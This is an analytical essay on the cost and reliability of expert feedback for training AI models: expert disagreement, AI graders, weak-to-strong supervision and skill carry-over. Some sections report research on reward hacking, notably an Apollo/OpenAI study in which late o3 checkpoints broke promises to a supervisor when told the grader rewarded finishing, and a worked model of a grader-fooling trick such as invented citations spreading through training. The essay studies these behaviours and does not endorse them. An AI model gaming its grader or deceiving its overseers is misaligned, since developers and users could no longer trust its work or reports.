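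Proponents also expect the help to improve. McAleese and colleagues point out that critics will become more capable while human intelligence stays the same. Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check. In an experiment that Leike described, one model learned to solve school mathematics problems correctly in a way that would convince a small checking model, while another learned to write wrong solutions that would fool it. As this training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution judged more accurately and more quickly. With ordinary training for correctness, they became less accurate. However, the model trained to convince the checker solved far fewer problems than it could have.

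When nobody knows the right verdict, a developer can partly measure how well evaluators judge by inserting known flaws into outputs and counting how many the evaluators catch, with and without help. Saunders and colleagues' evaluators still missed 55% of the planted flaws with help. Planted flaws may differ from the ones models make naturally, so a good score does not guarantee that evaluators will catch the natural ones.

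In *Alignment is not solved*, written after he had moved to Anthropic, Leike reported that his team "haven't really made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks", although they had focused their scalable oversight research on such tasks for much of 2025. He still thinks the problem is manageable, because people only need to supervise an AI researcher about as good as themselves, whose work they can read. Where they can't judge a result directly, they could have models replicate it many times. A reader objected in the comments that closely related models tend to share mistakes. If so, their agreement would be weak evidence that a result is right, as it is with AI graders.

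## How reliable are expert judgements, and how closely do AI graders match them?

Expert time is worth its price if experts agree on what good work is and AI graders cannot match them. If experts disagree widely, a developer that pays for one expert's verdict gets one opinion among several. The developer can get the same verdict for a few cents if AI graders match the experts. The five views make different assumptions about these conditions, and the evidence varies by field.

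### What an agreement rate means

Two judges can have a high agreement rate even when their judgements are barely related. For example, two lawyers who each accept most memos will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and the table applies it to two invented batches of 100 memos.

| | Mostly good memos | Half good, half flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Both lawyers accept | 70 | 40 |
| Only lawyer A accepts | 10 | 10 |
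| Only lawyer B accepts | 10 | 10 |
| Both reject | 10 | 40 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 68% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.60 |

In the first batch, each lawyer accepts 80 memos. If they picked those 80 at random, they would both accept 64% of the memos and both reject 4%, so they would agree 68% of the time. Kappa is therefore:

(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.38

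A developer that reports only the agreement rate can make a grader look good by testing it on work that is nearly all acceptable.

Disagreement among experts also limits what a test can show about a grader. Suppose every item has a right verdict and a wrong one, each expert finds the right one with probability p, and experts make their mistakes independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate A is

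A = p² + (1 − p)²

which gives p = [1 + √(2A − 1)] / 2.

| How often two experts agree | How often each is right | How often a majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 71% | 82% | 92% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. On these assumptions, a perfect grader would agree with an individual expert only 82% of the time, because the test would count the expert's mistakes against the grader. GDPval's AI grader, which agreed with experts 66% of the time, would be right about 75% of the time.

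Paying three experts instead of one would raise accuracy from 82% to 92%, but only if a right verdict exists and the experts' mistakes are independent. If the experts share a misconception, an AI grader that has learned it will score higher against their verdicts than one that is always right.

### Three psychiatrists, 360 responses

That assumption is doubtful in mental health care. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and ADHD. Four models wrote 90 responses each, and the psychiatrists did not know which model wrote which. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and "boundaries" (how clearly the response stated the limits of what an AI can do). Before starting,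 they spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and practising together.

The team measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. Researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The coefficients for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to 0.22–0.56.

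The experts disagreed on boundaries because they had different standards for a high score. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and later explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 responses that A gave a 4 on boundaries, C gave 163 a 2.

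The interviews showed wider differences of the same sort. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed those that couldn't. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and failed a safe but cold reply if it made someone close the chat. Expert C emphasised culture, since a reply that suits one community might be wrong for another.

Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging hides these differences. On boundaries, A's mean score was 3.8 and C's was 2.1. The midpoint is about 3, which makes the responses look middling, although A thought them good and C thought them inadequate. A model trained on such averages would learn a standard that no psychiatrist holds. They also doubt that more discussion would help, because either someone would have to give up a defensible clinical approach or the group would learn to conform. They recommend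 asking experts to state their approach before they begin and keeping the ratings from each approach separate.

However, the reliability figures probably overstate the problem for training. The psychiatrists' scores were typically about half a point from their average, not a large gap on a five-point scale. Like kappa, the coefficient falls when the items are similar, and four capable chatbots may have written responses of similar quality. It also counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. In RLHF, annotators usually compare two outputs, and a psychiatrist who scores everything a point lower would still prefer the same ones. C's scores for boundaries would mostly produce ties. The team did not collect comparisons, so it is unknown how often the three would have chosen different responses.

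Disagreement was greatest on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, with an average deviation of 0.60 points, and smallest on ADHD, at 0.46. The difference is statistically significant but small. The study had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, and each rated every response once, so it could not measure whether a psychiatrist would give the same response the same rating twice. Jafari and colleagues present the result as proof that such disagreement can occur, and they call for replication with other panels.

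If the disagreement reflects professional outlook, hiring more psychiatrists will show how the profession is divided but won't produce a right answer, so someone has to choose an approach. That can be simple for a crisis line, which can pick experts whose approach suits its callers, but it is harder for a general chatbot, whose users are in very different situations.

### Disagreements that money can fix

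Psychiatrists agree much more on some diagnoses than on others. In field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78. Combining many lawyers' comparisons can largely cancel out their individual mistakes, as it did in JudgmentBench.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested ways of getting reliable verdicts from experts who disagree. They had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by a model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team checked each researcher's preferences between proposals against those of the two researchers in the other pair.

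| Which preferences | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Discussion alone did not improve agreement. It helped only when preferences were also filtered by the researchers' own reported confidence. After discussion, researchers had strong confidence in 65 of 353 preferences, and fewer than 20 of those also had the two-point gap, so the 83% is a rough figure.

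The team recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. About 37% came from mistakes or unclear text: a researcher had misread the proposal, both found it confusing, they were unsure how far it answered the question, or one didn't know of earlier work. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work or different views of what makes a proposal valuable. More time and better-matched experts should reduce the disagreements caused by mistakes or unclear text. The disagreements over expectations and values are closer to what divided the psychiatrists, although running the experiments could settle some of them.

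Filtering makes each usable verdict expensive. Each researcher spent about half an hour on each set of three proposals, including discussion. With 45 sets and four researchers per set, that is about 90 hours, or $13,500 at $150 an hour. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, so each pair cost about $147.

### Experts and crowdworkers

Mitchell Gordon and others, cited by Jafari and colleagues, found that experts often leave disputes among crowdworkers unresolved and add new ones that stem from their professional perspectives. Gordon's group proposed a method called jury learning, in which a model predicts how individual annotators would judge an item and the developer decides whose predicted verdicts should count.

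This lets a developer trust different people on different questions. If judges make independent mistakes, the best way to combine their yes-or-no verdicts is to give each judge a weight of

log[p / (1 − p)]

where p is how often that judge is right on that type of question. Suppose a pharmacist is right about doses 90% of the time and a generalist 65% of the time. Their weights are 2.20 and 0.62, so the pharmacist outvotes three generalists but not four. On whether a reply is easy to read, both might be right 70% of the time, and their votes should count equally.

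A majority vote of 17 such generalists is needed to match the pharmacist's 90%. At $20 an hour each, they cost $340 an hour, compared with $180 for a pharmacist at the top medical rate. If generalists were right 75% of the time, a majority vote of seven would reach 93% for $140. The pharmacist is the better buy when generalists do little better than guessing, and the only option when they all make the same mistake.

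A professional title does not guarantee a high p. According to a meta-analysis that Jafari and colleagues cite, clinicians' predictions of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance. A developer should therefore give an expert's verdict on suicide risk little weight, however much it cost.

### AI graders and research proposals

On the 92 pairs in TASTE, the expert labels matched other researchers' scores an estimated 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the same pairs. The models' accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest.

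Even Fable 5's 60% may be partly luck. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, and the luckiest of 19 models guessing independently would score about 60% on average. But Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it did more reasoning while scoring one proposal at a time, which is some evidence of real ability.

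The other 18 models, including Anthropic's Opus 5, all scored within the range that guessing would produce.

Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, even though the rubric prohibited this. Examples of experts' preferences helped some models but not others. Models given these examples often relied on simple rules, such as favouring techniques that a particular researcher liked.

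The human figure covers only pairs on which one researcher was highly confident and saw a gap of at least two points. Across all their preferences, the researchers agreed no more often than chance, so the experts' advantage is limited to cases the team could identify only after paying for all the judgements. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post also objected that neither the people nor the model were at their best, since people had about ten minutes per proposal and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web.

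A model can also disagree with experts and be right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored research judgement by results instead of preferences. In each of eight AI research tasks, a model or human expert designed experiments, had a fixed coding agent run them, and used the results to decide what to try next. The score depended on how much compute the experiments needed to reach a given result. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as each task's best expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

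TasteVal and TASTE measure different skills. TasteVal gives the model a problem and feedback from experiments, while TASTE has it judge which proposal is better before anyone has done the work. But TasteVal shows why low agreement with experts doesn't prove poor judgement. If the experts' preferences are a weak guide to which research succeeds, a better judge would often disagree with them.

Results in other professions also vary. On GDPval, AI graders came within five points of the rate at which experts agree with each other, and they matched physicians on HealthBench's recurring criteria, but they were far worse than lawyers at ranking legal work. In graphic design, Full Bleed's *A designer-annotated benchmark for judging AI graphic design* reports that current AI judges do not match panels of professional designers. AI graders seem to do better when someone has reduced the judgement to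 a specific question, such as whether an answer tells the patient to seek emergency care, than when they have to decide which of several qualities matters most.

### Why a fixed test is not enough

Agreement tests normally use outputs from models that have not been trained against the grader. Training against the grader shifts a model's outputs towards whatever the grader scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake.

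A simple model shows how fast this can happen. Suppose that 99% of a model's attempts are honest and earn credit half the time. The other 1% use a trick, such as citing an invented source, which fools the grader 90% of the time. On a fixed test, the trick lowers the grader's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Now suppose that each round of training multiplies the share of each strategy by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The ratio of tricks to honest attempts after n rounds is

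(1 / 99) × (0.9 / 0.5)ⁿ

After eight rounds, 53% of attempts use the trick. After 12 rounds, 92% do, and the grader wrongly gives credit to 83% of all attempts. Real training is less regular, and penalties and fresh human checks can slow the trick's spread. But Scale AI's rubric experiment showed the same pattern with its weaker grader.

A model may also learn to work out what its grader will reward, a more general skill than any one trick. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). Ordinary scores can't reveal it, because a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the developer as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

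The team therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. They then gave each copy coding tasks in which it had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

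| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader rewarded. Across 14 coding tests with harmless differences of style, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions also chose the grader's preference over those of users and developers more often. Their choices between users and developers changed much less. Højmark and colleagues found a stronger effect in a model trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

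The strength of the trend in o3 varied from test to test, and the versions tested had none of the safety training that a released model gets. There are signs of similar behaviour in a released model, though they come from a reviewer's impression and not a controlled measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wants.

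Human experts can be fooled too, because a model can learn to please them just as it can learn to please an AI grader. In the earlier finding, for example, RLHF raised people's approval of programs without making the programs much more correct. Experts have an advantage only if they are harder to fool than the AI grader, or if they judge outputs from a model trained on a different grader's verdicts.

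### The measurement that would settle it

*Idea2Plan* (2025) checks AI graders against expert annotations of research plans. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,099 research proposals for SoundnessBench and collected expert judgements on 327 of them. These tests give partial answers, but both use fixed sets of text, so they can't show how accurate a grader remains when a model trains against it.

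A decisive experiment would follow one AI grader through a whole training run in one profession. The developer would train a model on the grader's verdicts and save several versions along the way. For each version, two experts who had no part in building the grader would independently judge the same outputs as the grader, without knowing which version wrote them. The main result would be the gap between how often the experts agree with each other and how often the grader agrees with them. The grader's agreement with the experts could mislead on its own, since it may fall only because the outputs have become harder to tell apart, in which case the experts would also agree with each other less often.

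To detect a fall in the grader's agreement from 70% to 60%, with an 80% chance of finding it if it is real, the developer needs about 350 outputs per version:

(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10² ≈ 353

This would cost about $300,000 with five versions, two experts per output and GDPval's price of $86 per judgement. For legal memos, at $1,671 for a pair of lawyers, it would cost about $2.9 million, or 1.5% of the price of the full set of 118,000 judgements. Measuring the gap itself to the same precision would take more outputs.

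The developer should also train a second copy of the model on expert judgements, with the same total budget, and have other experts compare the two finished models. If the grader's judgements stayed as close to the experts' and the model trained on them did as well as the other, the developer would have little reason to buy most expert labels in that field. If the grader's judgements drifted further from the experts', the developer would have to keep paying experts to judge the newest outputs. The experts and the grader may be making the same mistakes, so the tasks should include some with known outcomes, such as forecasts whose dates have passed or experiments that someone has since run.

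## Does training carry over to fields where no expert was paid to judge?

Developers can train models cheaply on mathematics and code because software checks the answers. If that training also makes models better at work such as law or nursing, developers can enter new professions without paying experts in them. Otherwise, they have to pay experts in each profession, and the cost grows with the number of professions.

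GDPval's 1,320 tasks can be used to roughly estimate how much money carryover could save. Suppose each one stands for a different kind of work, a model needs 1,000 training tasks to learn each kind, and each training task costs $1,500. Training the model on every kind would then cost $1.98 billion. If learning one kind of work also taught the model three others, the cost would fall to $495 million.

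Depue attributes most of models' weaknesses to missing data. He thinks models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had equally good data for those fields. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike describes a more hopeful possibility, in which a developer supervises the tasks that people can judge well and relies on the model to generalise to the rest. In the extreme version, the developer collects some ordinary human feedback and hopes that the model grasps human values from it. Leike was sceptical of that version but wanted to see the experiment.

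Depue and Leike could both be partly right, because Depue is talking about information and Leike about supervision. A model that has read a lot of law might need lawyers to judge only a few of its answers. But a model that has never seen how a hospital schedules its staff can't learn this from mathematics problems.

### From easy problems to hard ones

Easy problems are usually cheaper to judge, so developers would save money if training on them were enough. Early results were encouraging. In 2024, Peter Hase and others found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. The same year, Zhiqing Sun and others found that reward models trained on easy problems could generalise to harder ones, even where language models trained on the same easy problems did not.

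Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested this more finely. They took six sets of questions and the published results of thousands of models, then estimated each question's difficulty with a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[θ − β]))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, but it compares a model with a question. Kordi and colleagues divided each set into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one level at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

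Training helped most on questions close in difficulty to those used in training. As the difficulty gap widened, the gains shrank, and some models ended up worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, training on the easiest tenth of questions helped with other easy questions but not with the harder half.

The experiment probably understates what easy data can do. A tenth of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is only about 130 questions, and the models had already had extensive post-training. They also learned by imitating correct answers. Reinforcement learning did better in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), where Qwen models trained on 802 simpler problems improved on more complex ones. But the benefit was almost zero or negative on problems that presented the same procedure in a different form.

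Models also stop learning from easy tasks once they can solve most of them. In *Chart-RL* (2026), a model learning to read charts soon got about 90% of the easy training tasks right and then stopped improving. Its scores on two separate tests fell by about 1%, while training on hard tasks raised them by 17% and 12%. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) likewise found that models trained on hard problems could still solve simple ones, but not the reverse.

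A developer therefore can't buy only easy tasks, but it may not need the ones that are hardest for people. Kordi and colleagues found little relation between what is difficult for people and what is difficult for models. The strongest correlation, between answer length and difficulty for models on one mathematics set, was only 0.56. Some tasks that are hard for a model may be quick for a person to judge, and those tasks are the best value.

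### From a weak supervisor to a stronger model

People may eventually have to supervise models that know more than they do. In 2023, Collin Burns and others at OpenAI imitated that situation by having a small model supervise a large one. They trained the small model on half of a dataset with correct labels, had it label the other half, and trained the large model on those labels. They measured success by the share of the gap recovered:

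(student − weak supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that, on ordinary language tasks, a GPT-4-level model supervised by a GPT-2-level one recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. On reward modelling, Leike reports that the stronger model barely outperformed its supervisor. He took this as some evidence that ordinary RLHF won't scale, but noted that people differ from small models.

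Later work has nearly closed the gap on questions with definite answers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used a small network to predict from the weak model's internal activations which of its answers were right. They kept only the answers with the highest predicted chance of being right. In one test, the weak model got 4.27% of competition mathematics problems right, and the student was a larger model from the same family.

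| What the student learned from | Student's score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 18.9% |
| The weak model's answers, chosen at random | 26.0% |
| The weak model's answers, filtered | 26.6% |
| Correct answers | 27.4% |

The filtered answers gave the student 91% of the improvement that correct answers did. The weak model was more capable than its test score suggests, since 69% of the training answers that passed the filter were correct. The 2023 measure would be misleading here because it starts from the weak model's score of 4.27%, which would credit the student with recovering 63% of the gap before this training.

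The filter needs correct labels to train on. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on one set of mathematics problems and used it on another, but it worked less well when the task changed form, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. A filter for legal memos would probably need some memos that lawyers had already judged.

Progress on preferences is less secure. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent a week improving weak-to-strong methods for chat preferences and recovered 23% of the performance gap. A team of Claude agents then recovered 97% for about $18,000. But both models in the experiment were small, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished in production.

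Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, in a simplified theoretical model, a well-pretrained student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by its supervisor's bias. A strong model may therefore avoid learning its supervisor's random mistakes but still learn the consistent ones, as RLTHF's reward model can when it learns from GPT-4o's labels.

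### From mathematics and code to other professions

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning on 16 benchmarks, including tests in law, finance and medicine. Scores rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the fields each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 on tests of professional and factual knowledge.

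Individual models varied widely around these averages. Outside their training fields, changes in score ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24, and eight of the 18 models got worse even in their own fields. Some of the losses may have little to do with knowledge. One finance model's score on PubMedQA, a medical test, fell from 3.26% to 1.28%. The answers are yes, no or maybe, so guessing should score about 33%. The model was probably giving answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

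Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. The mathematics and code versions got worse outside their fields. The knowledge version improved at mathematics but got worse at knowledge questions, so buying expert data for a field doesn't guarantee a gain in that field. When they repeated the mathematics training with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, its scores in other fields rose by 1.41 points.

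*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper difference between Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, which were given the same training on 48,000 mathematics problems.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5% | 87.4% | 80.9% | 82.9% |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4% | 35.3% | 30.5% | 30.8% |
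| Health care exams (HEAD-QA) | 36.1% | 37.0% | 39.2% | 38.7% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2% | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |
| Knowing what to refuse (WildGuardTest) | 74.0% | 66.3% | 77.1% | 75.9% |

The health care scores hardly changed. The same training improved one model's planning and tool use but worsened the other's, so a developer can't assume that a result for one model will hold for another.

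Cheng and colleagues explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. Training makes strategies that earned rewards more common, and the change spreads to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. With one training problem, their result is

new share of a strategy ∝ old share × (growth in training)ᶜ

where c measures how similar the two problems look to the model. Suppose that a model solves a training problem by calculation 20% of the time and by looking up a rule 80% of the time, and that training reverses those shares. On a tax question where it started with the same habits, calculation rises to 80% if c is 1 and to 50% if c is 0.5. That helps if the question needs a calculation and hurts if it depends on the wording of a statute.

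The team's samples fit this account. Across 240 questions, the average number of strategies Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Training can also suppress a rare strategy that some problems need. On one mathematics competition, Qwen's success rate on the first try rose from 16% to 33%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 tries fell from 90% to 83%.

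Pretraining data also affects carry-over. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, code and science benefit from training in other fields, while fields that are rarer in pretraining data, such as simulation and working with tables, gain little from it. This supports Depue, since carry-over seems weakest where data was already scarce.

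The largest model in these two experiments had 32 billion parameters, and frontier models are far larger. Their developers don't publish what they train on, so a high score in law could come from carry-over or from legal tasks the developer bought.

### How much data a new skill takes

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host and a different Patel from Kourabi's co-author, thinks models learn so inefficiently that developers have to buy data for nearly every skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years, with 16 waking hours a day, that comes to

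2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 50,000 to a million times as much. Patel adds that developers need human examples before reinforcement learning so that some of the model's attempts succeed. He concludes from data vendors' job listings that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

One objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, too little to store what a frontier model holds in terabytes of parameters. Another objection is that people also learn from sight and sound. He points out that blind and deaf people receive much less of this data and are just as intelligent.

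A third objection is that the brain is simply bigger, and bigger models need less data. The standard formula for a model's prediction error, from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, is

error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and a and b are about 0.34 and 0.28. When a developer divides its computing optimally between the two, the second term is 0.82 times the third. An infinitely large model would eliminate the second term, so the third could grow 1.82-fold without increasing the error. That would cut the data needed by a factor of

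1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

which is close to Patel's figure of ten and nowhere near 50,000.

Experiments have found similar reductions in the data needed. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimated that with unlimited computing, training could match an ordinary method's results using 5.17 times less data, and they reduced the mathematics text needed by a factor of 17.5. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that replacing data with computing has diminishing returns.

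*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a forum post written before Patel's essay, makes a stronger objection. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how the world works, so comparing the teenager with a program that starts from nothing is unfair. In an experiment the post cites, people finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but took over 20 when researchers disguised its familiar objects. Language models with a good foundation can also learn quickly. They can often pick up a new notation from one example, although they don't normally retain it after the conversation ends.

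In the comments, the researcher Steven Byrnes answered that no existing program could spend 18 years in virtual worlds and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Patel makes a similar point about trained models, noting that an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

That second comparison matters more for the cost of experts than the million-fold figure does. Most pretraining text was nearly free, so needing a million times as much of it adds little to that cost. The cost depends on how many extra examples each new skill takes after pretraining, and the published cases vary widely. Vanguard's developers built a useful rubric from about 100 graded examples, while HealthBench took 262 physicians. In the calculation for GDPval's 1,320 kinds of work, needing 100 tasks for each kind instead of 1,000 would cut the cost from $1.98 billion to $198 million.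 If training on one kind also taught the model three others, the cost would fall to about $50 million.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that AI systems will need far fewer examples because they will invent better ways of learning. It argues that a model trained on chess may do poorly at Go, but the same learning method can master both. Recording 1,000 people in a job for four months would provide about 300 years of experience. At $150 an hour for a 40-hour week, their time would cost about $104 million per job, though much less if employers were already paying them to do the work.

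This is a forecast about future methods, and Forethought acknowledges that what models learn through reinforcement learning still carries over poorly. Until that changes, Patel's argument implies continued demand for experts, but not that the spending is wasteful. He notes that a developer can spread the cost of teaching a common skill over billions of uses. Carry-over would save the most on rare skills, because their cost is spread over fewer uses.

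### Knowing how, and knowing when to refuse

A model can have the ability to do a profession's work but lack the profession's standards. Suppose a company asks a lawyer to certify that nobody is suing it, and the only search on file covers one state. A model trained on other kinds of writing may produce a fluent certificate, while a careful lawyer would order more searches, limit the statement to that state or refuse to sign.

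Training on tasks that are cheap to judge may improve a model's ability while making it worse at knowing what to refuse and at following instructions. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Qwen gained 12 points on mathematics but lost 8 on knowing what to refuse and 7 on following instructions. Gemma lost only about a point on each, possibly because it had already been post-trained as an assistant and Qwen had not.

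There is also evidence that good conduct can carry over. In *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), a later project than Anthropic's similarly named weak-to-strong experiment, AI agents looked for ways to make models less deceptive. Their best method still worked in a separate audit using longer conversations, and on a model 4.5 times as large.

General honesty would help with the certificate, because an honest model would at least mention the missing searches. But an honest model still might not know how many searches are enough, or which gaps make a certificate unacceptable. None of these experiments tested professional standards like these, so the evidence for carry-over is weakest in the areas where mistakes could be most serious.

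A model may need fewer examples to learn a profession's standards than to learn the ability itself, because professions write down many of their rules. If so, a developer could train most of the ability on mathematics, code and general text, and pay lawyers mainly for cases where the right response is to refuse, ask a question or add a warning.

### Leaving one profession out

A decisive experiment would start from an open model whose full training data is public, so that researchers can rule out earlier expert training. They would choose five professions, such as law, medicine, accounting, engineering and social work, and compare four versions of the model in each:

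1. The starting model.
2. A version trained only on mathematics and code.
3. A version that also trains on expert tasks from the other four professions.
4. A version that also trains on expert tasks from all five.

The three trained versions should use the same amount of computing, and the last two the same number of expert tasks. Experts who had no part in the training would then judge the outputs without knowing which version wrote them. Half of the test would measure ability through ordinary work. The other half would measure standards, using requests that a careful professional would refuse, question or qualify. For each half, the share of the benefit that carries over is

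(version 3 − version 2) / (version 4 − version 2)

The gain from version 1 to version 2 would show how much mathematics and code contribute by themselves.

The last two versions would each use 5,000 expert tasks, so the researchers would need 1,250 tasks per profession. At $1,500 per task, the full set would cost $9.4 million. Testing each version on 350 outputs for ability and 350 for standards, with two experts per output at GDPval's $86, would add $2.4 million. The researchers should repeat the experiment with a much larger model, because carry-over may change with size.

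If version 3 came close to version 4 on both halves, developers could enter a new profession and pay its experts only for a final test. If it came close on ability alone, they would need experts mainly to teach standards. If it fell well short on both, they would have to pay experts to help train the model in each new profession.
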